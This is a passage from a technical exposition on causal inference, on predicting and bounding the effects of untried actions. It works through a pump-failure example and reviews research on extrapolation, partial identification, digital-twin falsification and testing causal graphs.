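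We can treat a suspected side effect of this kind as a change of setting. If fitting a jacket might also change how pumps fail, a selection node should point to failure, and the formula is no longer valid.

The experiments also have to cover the temperatures that the jacket produces. If the jacket kept bearings colder than they had ever been in the original plant, the oil might thicken and stop reaching them. The engineers would have no failure rate for such temperatures, and would have to assume how the risk changes below the coldest one they had tested.

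## Predicting beyond the range of past actions

When nobody has taken an action, no experiment has measured its effect. Every method of predicting that effect makes an assumption about how the effects of past actions continue beyond their range, whether or not its users chose that assumption. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) describes what some common methods do by default. Linear regression continues the line that best fits the training data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, returns the outputs of the closest training examples, however far away the new input is. A neural network's predictions depend on its activation functions and fitted weights, and different ways of training on the same data led to drastically different predictions outside the training range.

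Suppose the records determine exactly how a pump's damage depends on its flow between 4 and 12 units, but engineers know only that the curve has no jumps at lower flows. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that whatever curve the engineers use to predict damage at lower flows, there is a continuous curve that fits all the records and, if it were the true one, would make those predictions wrong by any chosen amount.

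Extrapolation is possible if the true curve belongs to a family in which the recorded part determines the rest. Two points determine a straight line, for example, and three determine a parabola. A weaker assumption may only limit the error. If damage never changes by more than K per unit of flow, two curves that agree throughout the recorded range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it. For interventions that remove confounding, Christiansen and colleagues therefore bound the extra squared error by 4K²δ², so doubling the distance quadruples the bound.

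### A measured step between action and outcome

An action can lie outside the range of past actions even though everything it does to the pump lies inside the range of past conditions. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, show how to use this when the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable. Their model has two equations:

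    Z = MA + V
    Y = l(Z) + U

Here A is the action, Z the intermediate variable and Y the outcome. M is a fixed number, or a matrix if there are several variables, and l is an unknown function. V and U are all other influences, and U averages zero. Past actions must be independent of both, which means they can't have been chosen in response to V or U. But V and U may be related to each other. For example, a damaged impeller might reduce a pump's flow and also harm the pump in another way.

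Suppose operators control the flow by closing a valve, and have used every setting from 0 to 2 turns. Let a be the number of turns, and let V be normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2:

    flow   = 10 − 2a + V
    damage = (flow − 6)² + U

The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so the average damage is (4 − 2a)² + 4. This is 20 with the valve fully open, 8 after one turn and 4 after two. A straight line through the endpoints predicts −4 after three turns, which is impossible, and a random forest would predict about 4. The equations give 8. Damage rises again because the pump runs best at a flow of 6 and the third turn takes the average flow below that.

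A parabola through the three averages also gives 8, but only because damage is quadratic in flow in this example. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two systems of this form can have the same average outcome for every past action but different average outcomes for a new one.

Recording the flow as well as the damage provides the missing information. Engineers who know the form of the equations, but not M or l, can proceed as follows:

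1. Regress flow on the valve setting. Because the setting is independent of V, this gives the average flow, 10 − 2a.
2. Subtract that average from the flow in each record. The remainder is V.
3. Fit damage as the sum of a curve in the flow and a curve in V.
4. Calculate the flow that each recorded V would produce after three turns, read the damage off the first curve, and take the average.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

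    E[Y | Z = z, V = v] = l(z) + λ(v),   where λ(v) = E[U | V = v]
    E[Y | do(a*)]       = E[l(Ma* + V)]

The second equation has no U term because setting the valve from outside does not change U, which still averages zero.

Step 3 deals with the hidden confounding. Once we know V, the rest of the variation in flow comes from the valve setting, which is unrelated to U, so econometricians call V a control variable. For example, a flow of 6 after two turns means that V is 0, while the same flow with the valve open means that V is −4. Because the flow is the same, any difference in average damage comes from λ. If the operators had used only one setting, flow and V would always have moved together, and we could not have separated the two curves. With varied settings and smooth curves, the data determine l up to a constant, which the zero average of U fixes.

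The calculation also requires that the records include the flows the new action would produce. After three turns the average flow is 4, and about 16% of the records at two turns have a flow below 4. V is normally distributed and can take any value, so in theory the method works for any number of turns, but the records contain fewer and fewer of the low flows that more turns would produce. After four turns the average flow would be 2, and only about 2% of the records at two turns are that low.

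### What the records cannot show about the valve

After six turns, the equation gives an average flow of −2, which closing a valve cannot produce. The linear rule must therefore fail somewhere, and records that stop at two turns do not show where. Four different valves could have produced the same records:

| What the third turn does | Average flow | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the flow by 2, as before | 4 | 8 |
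| Nothing, because the valve has reached its stop | 6 | 4 |
| Reduces the flow by 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Shuts off the flow completely | 0 | 36 |

The answer of 8 also assumes that V varies as much after three turns as before. If the narrower opening made the flow less steady and raised the standard deviation of V from 2 to 4, the average damage would be 20, even if the average flow were 4 as predicted. Finally, as with the water jacket in the previous section, the action must affect the outcome only through the intermediate variable and leave the pump's other mechanisms unchanged.

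Knowing the damage curve well does not make up for ignorance about the valve. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for the related task of predicting the outcome from the intermediate variable after a new action. They assume that the outcome depends linearly on that variable, that a hidden factor affects both, and that the variable can be any continuous function of the action. Under these assumptions, the records do not determine the best predictor, and any predictor other than the true line can be arbitrarily bad.

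The method substitutes an easier question. Nobody can learn from the plant's records how much damage three turns of the valve would do, but an engineer can take the valve to a workbench and measure how much water it passes.

### When nobody measured the intermediate variable

A plant may have camera images or vibration readings instead of a flow meter. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore extend the method to a hidden Z that determines such readings. They train an encoder, a network that compresses the readings into a few numbers, to keep all the information about Z and to make its average output change linearly with the action. They prove that, under some further technical conditions, such an encoder recovers Z up to an affine transformation, meaning it may shift, stretch or mix the true variables. This is harmless because a linear response to the action stays linear after such a transformation.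 The actions must also be able to move every hidden variable independently, so there must be at least as many actions as hidden variables.

In their simulations, an ordinary network trained to predict outcomes directly from actions failed outside the training range. Their method succeeded, and did better when the past actions covered a wider range. With up to ten hidden variables, training actions between −1 and 1, and test actions between −3 and −1, it did about as well as a version given the true hidden variables. But all the simulated systems responded linearly to the actions, so the results are no evidence that a real valve would respond linearly.

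### Adding the effects of familiar actions

For a new combination of familiar actions, the assumption is about how effects combine. Take the two pumps that operators have throttled separately but never together, and suppose the records give the risk that their line overheats:

| | Pump 2 at full speed | Pump 2 throttled |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 at full speed | 5% | 9% |
| Pump 1 throttled | 8% | never tried |

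Adding the two increases to the baseline gives 12% for the untried combination. Multiplying the risks, on the ground that throttling pump 1 raises the risk by a factor of 1.6 and throttling pump 2 by a factor of 1.8, gives 14.4%. But if the line stays cool as long as either pump runs at full speed, the true risk might be 40%. We can write the risk as

    risk in % = 5 + 3a₁ + 4a₂ + γa₁a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for a throttled pump and 0 otherwise. The last term is zero in every record, so the data fit equally well with γ = 0, which gives 12%, and with γ = 28, which gives 40%.

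Effects that do not add up in the measurements may still add up on some other scale. If one action doubles a pump's vibration and another triples it, their effects add on a logarithmic scale, and the two together multiply the vibration by six. von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, learn such a scale from data. They had experiments on cells in mind, in which biologists have switched off single genes and want to predict the effect of switching off several. In their model, each action shifts a hidden state by a fixed amount, and an unknown function f turns that state into measurements:

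    hidden state = usual state + Wa
    measurement  = f(hidden state)

The vector a records how much of each action someone applied, and each column of the matrix W is the shift that one action causes. If the usual state is Gaussian, f is smooth and invertible, and past actions shifted the hidden state in every direction, then the data determine the hidden state up to a rotation or reflection. They also determine the full distribution of measurements after a new action, provided that the action's difference from the baseline is a weighted sum of the differences for past actions. Results for the baseline and two single actions are therefore enough to predict the effect of the two actions together.

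The function f can be nonlinear, so the model can represent some interactions between actions. But it cannot represent two actions that together shift the hidden state by more than the sum of their separate shifts. If throttling both pumps starts a process in the line that throttling only one does not, the prediction will be wrong even though the model fits all the earlier data.

### Identifying a representation without extrapolating from it

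Recovering the hidden state correctly is not enough to predict the effect of a new action. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with two hidden variables and three actions. The first action raises one variable by 1, the second raises the other by 1, and the third raises both by 1. Data on the baseline and the first two actions determine the hidden state and both of those shifts. But nobody can predict the third action's effect from these data, because nobody has taken that action and observed that its effect equals the other two combined.

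They also point out that the data can determine the shifts of past actions even if those shifts depend on the actions in a complicated way. Linearity matters only for predicting the shift of a new action, because we have only a description of that action. To predict the effects of an entirely new kind of action, they suggest describing each action by known features and assuming that shifts are linear in those features. This resembles Lancaster's treatment of new goods and fails in the same way if the list omits a feature that matters.

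*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this point. For each action and hidden state, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability under the action to its probability under the baseline. If two models agree on all past actions, some relabelling of the hidden states makes their log-ratios match for every past action. The models agree on a new action exactly when the same relabelling makes their log-ratios match for that action too. This is not guaranteed without an assumption about how actions are related.

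One sufficient condition is that these quantities depend linearly on known features of the actions, and that the new action's features are a weighted sum of those of past actions, with weights that add up to 1. Some weights may be negative, so this allows extrapolation. For example, three turns of the valve equal twice two turns minus one turn. The engineer has to assume that the effects of the turns follow the same arithmetic.

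### Limiting which actions interact

Ten actions that are each either on or off have 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone is likely to test. *Intervention Generalization* reduces the number by assuming that some actions do not interact. Suppose the distribution of outcomes x is proportional to a product of two factors, and that actions 1 and 3 never enter the same factor:

    p(x; a₁, a₂, a₃) ∝ f₁(x; a₁, a₂) × f₂(x; a₂, a₃)

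If experimenters have tried actions 1 and 2 together, 2 and 3 together, and 2 alone, they can calculate the effect of all three:

    p(x; 1,1,1) ∝ p(x; 1,1,0) × p(x; 0,1,1) / p(x; 0,1,0)

If a pump fails 20% of the time after action 2 alone, 50% after actions 1 and 2, and 33% after actions 2 and 3, the odds of failure are 1/4, 1 and 1/2. The odds after all three actions are therefore 1 × 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 2, a failure rate of 67%.

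In the simplest version of the method, the experimenters must have tried every combination of the actions that share a factor, with all other actions switched off. For ten actions in a row, each sharing factors only with its neighbours, this takes 20 experiments. Testing one action at a time is not enough, because it doesn't show the joint effect of two actions in the same factor. The method also requires that the same outcomes are possible under every combination, so it cannot predict a kind of failure that occurs only under the new combination.

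Yi and colleagues give a similar result for models in which any two actions may interact but no three do. With ten actions, 56 experiments (the baseline, each single action and each pair) are enough to determine the results of all 1,024 combinations.

Both results rely on certain interactions being absent, and those interactions can be the dangerous ones. Suppose a tank with three outlets bursts 1% of the time when at least one outlet is open, and 90% of the time when all three are closed. Experiments on every combination except all three closed would show a risk of 1%, so a model without three-way interactions would predict 1% for closing all three.

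*Synthetic Combinations* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar, 2023) presents a method that works without knowing in advance which actions interact. It models the outcome for each unit, such as a plant or a patient, as a sum of terms, one for every subset of the actions. It assumes that only a few terms are nonzero and that the units resemble one another. With N units, p actions, s nonzero terms and a fixed degree of resemblance, the number of observations required grows roughly as N + s²p, whereas testing every combination of actions on every unit would take N × 2^p observations.

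The assumption that a few terms are enough can fail for rare disasters. If a tank had ten outlets and burst only when all ten were closed, the increase in risk of 89 percentage points would be spread evenly over 1,024 terms of less than 0.1 points each. A method that keeps only a few terms would miss most of that increase.

### Borrowing from other plants without a causal graph

An action may be new in one plant but familiar in others. The previous section used a selection diagram to decide what carries over. Squires, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Imputation via Synthetic Interventions*, use a low-rank assumption instead. Each action has a short list of hidden numbers that is the same in every setting, and each setting has its own weights for them. A table of settings and actions then contains much less independent information than its size suggests, so engineers may be able to fill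 in its gaps. Suppose three plants have recorded how much each action heats a bearing, in degrees:

| Plant | Half speed | Restart | Reverse flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 10 | never tried |

In plants A and B, the figure for reversing the flow is half the figure for half speed plus the figure for a restart. Applying the same weights to plant C gives 15 + 10 = 25 degrees.

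Squires and colleagues show that tables of this kind arise when an action sets a few hidden inputs and every variable responds linearly, with strengths that may differ from plant to plant. A selection diagram alone would not give a prediction here, since all the mechanisms may differ, so the prediction depends on the assumption of linearity. Ribot, Squires and Uhler (2024), in *Causal Imputation for Counterfactual SCMs*, derive a similar table, with an added constant for each action, for settings that differ in the system's state before the action.

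The weights carry over if two further assumptions hold. The new action's hidden numbers must be a weighted sum of those of the actions already tried in plant C, and plant C must vary only in ways that plants A and B also do. Squires and colleagues describe a statistical test of the second assumption that compares results for actions tried in all the plants. Such a test can miss a danger specific to the new action. If plant C pumps a slurry whose solids enter the bearing only when the flow reverses, its results for half speed and restarts would look normal, but the estimate of 25 degrees could be far too low.

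### Physical laws

A model with physical laws built in can still fail to extrapolate, even though those laws also hold for untried actions. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, using neural networks that stand in for convection, which happens on too small a scale for most climate models to simulate. One network had no physical constraints. Others were penalized in training for violating the conservation of mass, energy and radiation, and another satisfied those laws to within machine precision by design. They all failed in a simulated climate 4°C warmer than the one they had learned from, with errors such as overestimating fivefold how much convection moistens the air.

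The conservation laws gave four equations for the networks' 218 outputs, so they left most of the answer open. Similarly, if a pump sends 10 units of water to two outlets, the outflows must total 10, but they could be 9 and 1 or 2 and 8. Conservation can therefore rule out some predictions for a new valve setting, but it can't identify the right one.

Physics helped more when Beucler and colleagues used it to choose the model's variables. Warmer air can hold much more water vapour, so a warmer climate has humidities far above any in the training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, changes little as the climate warms, so a network that receives it can interpolate within the range of its training data. Using relative humidity and rescaling the outputs in a similar way greatly reduced the errors, although some remained because convection reaches higher in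 a warmer atmosphere.

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant rising air would be. Networks with such inputs stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models, including tests 8°C warmer than the training data. The tests were offline, so the networks did not have to work from their own earlier predictions. The researchers chose the variables by checking which ones carried over from a cold simulation to one 4°C warmer, which can't be done for an action that has never been taken.

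Familiar inputs help predict the effects of a novel action only if they still lead to the same outputs. For example, an engineer might describe a pump by the ratio of its flow to its speed. A pump running faster than ever before could still have a ratio that appears often in the records. The engineer can use those records to predict the damage at the new speed if damage depends only on the ratio. But if the new speed also makes the pipes resonate, the prediction will be wrong, even though the ratio looks normal.

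## Bounding an effect that cannot be identified, and refuting a model

Sometimes engineers cannot defend any assumption strong enough to give a single value for an effect. The records may still rule out some values, and in 1989 and 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to work out which ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews the research that followed. It treats identification as a matter of degree, in which data and assumptions together confine an effect to a range.

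### Worst-case bounds

In the pump records, operators throttled 260 of 1,000 pumps, and 76 of those failed. They ran the other 740 at full speed, and 88 failed. Suppose we want to know how many would fail if a controller throttled all 1,000. The records already contain the answer for the 260 pumps that operators throttled. For the other 740 the answer is missing, because nobody throttled them:

    P(fail | do(a)) = P(fail | a) × P(a) + r × (1 − P(a))

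Here r is the share of the remaining pumps that would have failed under action a. The records contain no information about r, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Substituting those two values gives Manski's worst-case bounds:

    lowest  = P(fail | a) × P(a)
    highest = P(fail | a) × P(a) + 1 − P(a)

If none of the 740 pumps would fail when throttled, the total is 76 failures, or 7.6%. If all of them would, it is 816, or 81.6%. For full speed, 88 failures are known and the outcomes of 260 pumps are unknown, so the bounds are 8.8% and 34.8%. Nobody can tighten these bounds without a further assumption, because every value in each range is the true failure rate of some possible plant with the same records.

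The two ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from the records which setting is safer. Throttling every pump instead of none could lower the failure rate by as much as 27.2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 72.8. Molinari shows that worst-case bounds on the difference between two actions always include zero, so without assumptions we cannot tell from records whether an action helps or harms.

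The distance between the bounds is 1 − P(a), which is 74 percentage points for throttling and 26 for full speed. The less often operators have taken an action, the wider its range. Nobody has reversed the flow, so the range for that action runs from 0% to 100%, as it would with no records.

Long sequences of actions have the same problem even when each action is familiar. If operators throttled a random 26% of the pumps each hour, only about 0.5% of pumps would be throttled four hours in a row. The bounds for that sequence would be 99.5 percentage points apart.

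### Why records can refute a simulator but not certify it

Wide bounds are of limited help in choosing an action, but they can show that a model is wrong. Whatever the hidden factors, the records are consistent with at most 34.8% of the pumps failing at full speed, so a world model that predicts half would fail must be wrong. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea a general test for digital twins, which are simulators designed to predict how a real process will respond to actions.

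They call a twin interventionally correct if, for every action sequence and almost every starting state, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have if someone imposed that sequence. The twin has to get the probabilities right, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen to each pump. This is enough for planning, including planning with policies that respond to new readings along the way.

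As in the example of the three plants, a twin can be correct for one process and wrong for another with identical records, so without further assumptions we cannot confirm from observational data that a twin is correct. Cornish and colleagues prove this for any action sequence that operators did not always follow.

Certification becomes possible if the data are unconfounded, as in a randomised trial. Cornish and colleagues also show that there is no confounding if the recorded history and the actions fully determine each outcome, a condition they think may be reasonable in some low-level engineering settings. For most data, they consider the assumption of no confounding tenuous. They therefore look for evidence against a twin by testing statements that must be true if the twin is correct, such as that its average prediction lies within the bounds.

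Checking a model against the bounds can give a different result from comparing it directly with the records. In the pump example, a correct model of the first plant predicts failure rates of 12% with throttling and 24% at full speed. The recorded rates are 29.2% and 11.9%, so a direct comparison would count against the correct model, even though its predictions fall within the bounds.

However, the original model, which predicts 29.2% and 11.9%, also passes. A model that reproduces the recorded rates always passes, because setting r equal to the recorded rate gives a value inside the bounds. The test can identify disagreements between a model and the records that no amount of confounding could explain, but it cannot detect when a model's predictions reflect the operators' habits.

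### Bounds that use readings taken along the way

Manski's bounds can use what the records show before the first action, but not what they show between actions. Cornish and colleagues derive bounds that can use both. Suppose operators at another plant start 900 of 1,000 pumps at full speed and the other 100 throttled. After an hour, 100 of the 900 are running hot. Operators throttle 90 of these hot pumps, and 36 of the 90 fail. They also throttle 10 of the 800 cooler pumps.

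The sequence "full speed, then throttle" occurs in 100 of the 1,000 records, so Manski's bounds for it are 90 percentage points apart. But we may only want to know, of the pumps that would run hot after an hour at full speed, how many would fail if a controller then throttled them.

This group is known to include 100 pumps. It might also include the 100 that operators throttled from the start, since nobody saw how hot they would have run at full speed. The new bounds use every case that matches the question up to the point where its actions depart from the sequence, which here means all 200 pumps. Of these, 90 followed the whole sequence, and 36 of those failed. The failure rate is therefore between 18%, if none of the other 110 would have failed, and 73%, if all of them would have. The new bounds are 55 percentage points apart instead of 90.

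The width of the bounds is again one minus the share of the retained cases that followed the sequence. The bounds are therefore most useful where operators nearly always respond to a given reading in the same way. They work only for ranges of readings, such as a bearing above 80 degrees. Cornish and colleagues prove that no useful bounds exist for the exact value of a continuous reading without further assumptions.

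With limited data, the bounds and the twin's average prediction are both estimates. The test puts a margin of error around each and rejects the twin only if the two still don't overlap. For n cases, the margin is

    (highest outcome − lowest outcome) × √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

where α is the accepted chance of a false rejection. For the original plant, with 1,000 records, 1,000 simulated runs and α at 5%, each margin is 4.3 points. A twin would have to predict more than 43.4% failures at full speed before the test rejected it, although anything above 34.8% is outside the bounds.

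### Testing a simulator of the human body

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology. They compared the simulator with the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, covering each patient's first four hours in the unit. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Each dose had five levels, so there were 25 possible actions an hour.

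The researchers used 583 of the patients to choose which predictions to test, and the other 11,094 to test them. Each hypothesis concerned the average of one quantity, such as sodium in the blood, in one group of patients after one sequence of doses. It stated either that Pulse's average was not below the lower bound or that it was not above the upper bound. The researchers tested 1,442 hypotheses using 26,115 simulated patients. They corrected for the number of tests, so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

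The test rejected 85 hypotheses, including 24 about chloride, 21 about sodium, 13 about potassium and 10 about skin temperature. Pulse's chloride levels and skin temperatures were consistently too low, and its sodium and glucose levels were consistently too high. A developer can act on findings like these, and a doctor can give those outputs less weight.

These 85 rejections covered nine quantities. Manski's bounds, which ignore the readings between doses, led to only 22 rejections out of 690 hypotheses. One of the 22 concerned the pressure of oxygen in the arteries, which was not among the nine quantities.

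Comparing Pulse's output directly with the records would have been misleading in several cases. Cornish and colleagues show results for bicarbonate in the blood for two combinations of patients and doses. The test refuted Pulse after the first hour in one of them, even though Pulse's average was closer to the recorded average there. In the other, the gap was larger, but hidden differences between patients could have accounted for it. For glucose, two pairs of histograms looked almost identical, but the test rejected Pulse for only one pair.

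The method needs a lowest and a highest possible outcome, but blood chemistry measurements have no set limits. The researchers therefore capped each quantity below at the 20th percentile of comparable records and above at the 80th. A simulated sodium level far above the 80th percentile counts the same as one just above it, so the test could miss errors in the extreme values that matter most for safety. The test also assumes that the process will keep behaving as it did when the records were made.

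The test cannot assess predictions about novel actions, because it never rejects a hypothesis unless at least one recorded case followed the whole action sequence and showed the readings in question. With 25 possible actions each hour, there are 390,625 possible four-hour sequences, so at least 97% of them appear nowhere in the records of 11,677 patients. Pulse could be very wrong about any of those sequences and still pass. The test also rejected none of the hypotheses about heart rate or breathing rate, but this does not show that Pulse simulates them correctly.

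### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Molinari recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. The table does this for the pump records. Throttled pumps run at half speed, and no operator has run a pump at a tenth of full speed.

| Assumption | Failures if throttled | Failures at full speed | Failures at a tenth of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6–81.6% | 8.8–34.8% | 0–100% |
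| Hidden factors change the odds of throttling at most 5 times | 11.9–71.1% | 9.4–24.3% | 0–100% |
| Hidden factors change the odds of throttling at most 2 times | 18.4–50.9% | 10.3–15.0% | 0–100% |
| Operators throttle the riskier pumps | 7.6–29.2% | 11.9–34.8% | 0–100% |
| Slowing a pump never makes it fail | 7.6–16.4% | 16.4–34.8% | 0–16.4% |
| Slowing a pump never saves it | 16.4–81.6% | 8.8–16.4% | 16.4–100% |

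The second and third rows use a sensitivity model, which allows some hidden confounding but limits its strength. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) describes a common one, the marginal sensitivity model. It assumes that, among cases with the same recorded history, learning the hidden factors would change the odds of an action by at most a factor of Λ, so Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. When there are only two outcomes, the limit applies directly to r. The share of the other pumps that would fail and the share that would survive must each be within a factor of Λ of the corresponding recorded share.

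If the engineers choose too small a Λ, the answer can be precise but wrong. At Λ = 2, full speed appears clearly safer, with at most 15.0% failures against at least 18.4% for throttling. In the first plant, the true failure rates are 24% at full speed and 12% with throttling. Wear multiplies the odds of throttling there by about 26, from about 0.35 to 9, and the engineers can't learn this from the records.

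The right value of Λ also depends on the version of the model. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) defines the limit in terms of the outcome itself. By that definition, the first plant needs a Λ of only 4.9, because a pump that would fail when throttled has odds of 76 to 44 of being one the operators chose. For sequences of two actions, *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) sets a separate limit at each step.

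*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a simpler model, in which the engineer picks a number ε for how much riskier the throttled pumps are than the others would be at the same setting. The unknown r is then the recorded rate divided by ε for throttling, and multiplied by ε for full speed:

    throttle every pump: 7.6% + 21.6% / ε
    full speed for all:  8.8% + 3.1% × ε

The three plants that produced identical records differ only in ε. With ε = 1, there is no hidden difference and full speed is safer. With ε = 2.46, the setting doesn't affect the risk, and with ε = 4.92, throttling halves it. An engineer who is confident that the throttled pumps are at least three times as risky as the rest can conclude that throttling is safer, but that confidence has to come from knowledge of bearings and operators.

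A weaker assumption is that operators tend to throttle the riskier pumps, without specifying how much riskier those pumps are. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls this monotone treatment selection. Under this assumption, the pumps that operators left unthrottled would, if throttled, fail no more often than the 29.2% recorded for throttled pumps. This removes most of the upper part of the range of possible failure rates under throttling, but it doesn't settle which setting is safer.

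None of these assumptions helps bound the effect of running a pump at a tenth of full speed. They all relate an action's missing outcomes to its recorded ones, and this action has no recorded outcomes.

Monotone treatment response, an assumption about the pump itself, can narrow the bounds. If slowing a pump never makes it fail, the 836 pumps that survived would also have survived at a tenth of full speed, so at most the other 164 (16.4%) would fail. Molinari notes that such bounds are informative even for an action that nobody has taken. But the opposite assumption, that slowing a pump never saves it, fits the records equally well and puts the risk between 16.4% and 100%. Both assumptions would be wrong for a pump that benefits from half speed but seizes at a tenth because too little oil reaches the bearing.

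A limit on how steeply the risk can change, like the one in the previous section, also gives bounds for untried actions. Suppose the plant now records wear, so the engineers know that the risk is 24% at full speed and 12% at half speed. If each percentage point of speed changes the risk by at most half a point, the risk at a tenth of full speed, which is 40 points below half speed, is at most 32%. The true limit must be at least 0.24, because the risk falls by 12 points between full and half speed, but the engineers cannot tell from the records whether it stays below 0.5 at untried speeds.

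Some records narrow the bounds because different people acted differently. Suppose pumps are randomly assigned to two crews. The first crew behaves as before, while the second throttles 90% of its pumps, and 10.8% of all its pumps are throttled and fail. From the second crew's records, the risk of failure if every pump were throttled is between 10.8% and 20.8%. Since both crews look after the same mix of pumps, the true risk must lie in both crews' ranges. If the ranges did not overlap, the assumption that the crews had similar pumps would be false. The next section discusses such tests.

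### When all the models that fit agree

The bounds show how far apart two models can be while fitting the same records. If all the models that fit the records predict the same effect for an action, engineers can rely on that prediction without finding out which model is right. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens. If every possible causal model is a candidate, predictions for an untried action range from 0% to 100%, so the models can agree only if the candidates are limited.

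In the basic version of the method, engineers know which variables affect which, and every variable is either on or off. Each equation is then a table that gives a variable's value for every combination of its causes' values. Records fill in the rows for combinations that have occurred. If m rows are blank, 2^m models fit the records perfectly. More records will fill some of the blanks, but not those for combinations that the behaviour policy never produces.

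Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that disagreement between models that fit the records sets a minimum error for any method that learns from records alone. If two such models disagree about 40% of the interventions under consideration, whatever model the method picks will be wrong about at least 20% of them on average for at least one possible truth.

Their own method therefore adds experiments. Among the interventions on which the remaining models disagree, it finds the one that departs least from the observed state, carries it out on the real system, and discards the models that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until no intervention within a chosen distance of that state can separate the models that are left. If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining models now predict every intervention within that distance correctly, including those that nobody carried out.

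Testing safer actions could in principle settle a question about a dangerous one. For example, suppose that in every candidate model, closing a valve harms the pump only by reducing the flow. Engineers could then reduce the flow in another way and eliminate the models that mispredict the damage.

The method checks every model that fits the data. Training a handful of networks and looking for disagreement is less reliable, because the networks may agree by chance or because they were trained the same way. When the data are noisy, the method keeps every model that fits nearly as well as the best one, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

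Khanzadeh and colleagues tested it on neural networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the correct label depends on whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. When the experimenters changed a single digit or its colour, the networks gave answers that disagreed with the shape-based rule 26% of the time, because they had learned to use colour.

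The researchers then audited 18 networks built so that their true workings could be checked. The method needed an average of 13.6 changes to an image to issue a certificate. The candidates included the truth for 96% of the images, and all 1,728 runs on those images produced a certificate that held for every permitted intervention.

Three of the networks had a hidden route that no candidate model included. When the experimenters could also set one of the network's internal values directly, 97% of runs at the largest permitted cost ended with a wrong certificate. The method tests only the interventions on which the candidates disagree. Here they all made the same false prediction, and nothing in the procedure indicated a problem.

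The same could happen with reversed flow if no candidate model allowed for oil failing to reach the bearing. Random trials offer some protection because they include interventions on which the candidates agree. Twenty random trials exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. If the surviving models are wrong on 1% of the permitted interventions, about 300 random trials give a 95% chance of detecting the error.

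## Testing structural assumptions without new experiments

Engineers choose candidate models by making structural assumptions about which variables affect which, and which mechanisms stay the same. Some of these assumptions have consequences that engineers can check in existing records.

### A missing arrow and what it implies

Predicting the effect of a water jacket from that of throttling, as in an earlier example, requires that throttling prevents failures only by cooling the bearing. If no hidden factor affects more than one of the recorded variables, the graph is:

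    throttle setting → bearing temperature → failure

The graph has no arrow directly from the setting to failure, so among pumps with equally hot bearings, the failure rate should be the same at both settings. Statisticians call this a conditional independence, meaning that once we know the temperature, also knowing the setting doesn't help us predict failure. The table shows 1,000 pumps from a plant that fits the graph and 1,000 from a plant that does not.

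| Bearing and setting | Pumps | Failures, first plant | Failures, second plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, throttled | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Hot, full speed | 300 | 90 | 90 |
| Cool, throttled | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| Cool, full speed | 200 | 20 | 24 |

In the first plant, 30% of hot pumps and 10% of cool ones fail, whether throttled or at full speed. In the second, 5% of cool pumps fail when throttled and 12% at full speed. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times, so the engineers should reject the graph. The test does not identify the error. Throttling may also reduce the load on the bearing, or a hidden factor may link two of the variables. In either case, the prediction about the jacket is no longer justified.

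In larger graphs, d-separation is a rule for finding the implied independences by tracing paths. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless both neighbouring arrows on the path point into the variable. Such a path is already blocked, and holding the variable fixed opens it. The number of independences grows quickly, but most follow from a few others. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives a graph of seven recorded variables, some with hidden common causes, that implies 753 independences. Testing five of them is enough, and the paper's algorithm lists which ones to test.

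### Constraints that survive hidden causes

A hidden cause can remove an independence and still leave something to test. Suppose demand for water influences the throttle setting, the setting influences bearing temperature, and temperature influences failure, while unrecorded wear affects both the setting and failure. Suppose also that demand has no other route to failure. This assumption does not imply that demand and failure are independent among cases with the same setting or temperature, because wear connects them in those cases.

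It does imply an equation, known as a Verma constraint. With a for demand, b for the setting, c for temperature and d for failure, this quantity must be the same at every level of demand:

    Σ_b P(d | a, b, c) P(b | a)

For pumps with hot bearings, the figures might be:

| Demand | Pumps throttled | Hot pumps that fail, throttled | Hot pumps that fail, full speed | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
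| Low | 50% | 44% | 36% | 40% |
| High | 25% | 52% | 36% | 40% |

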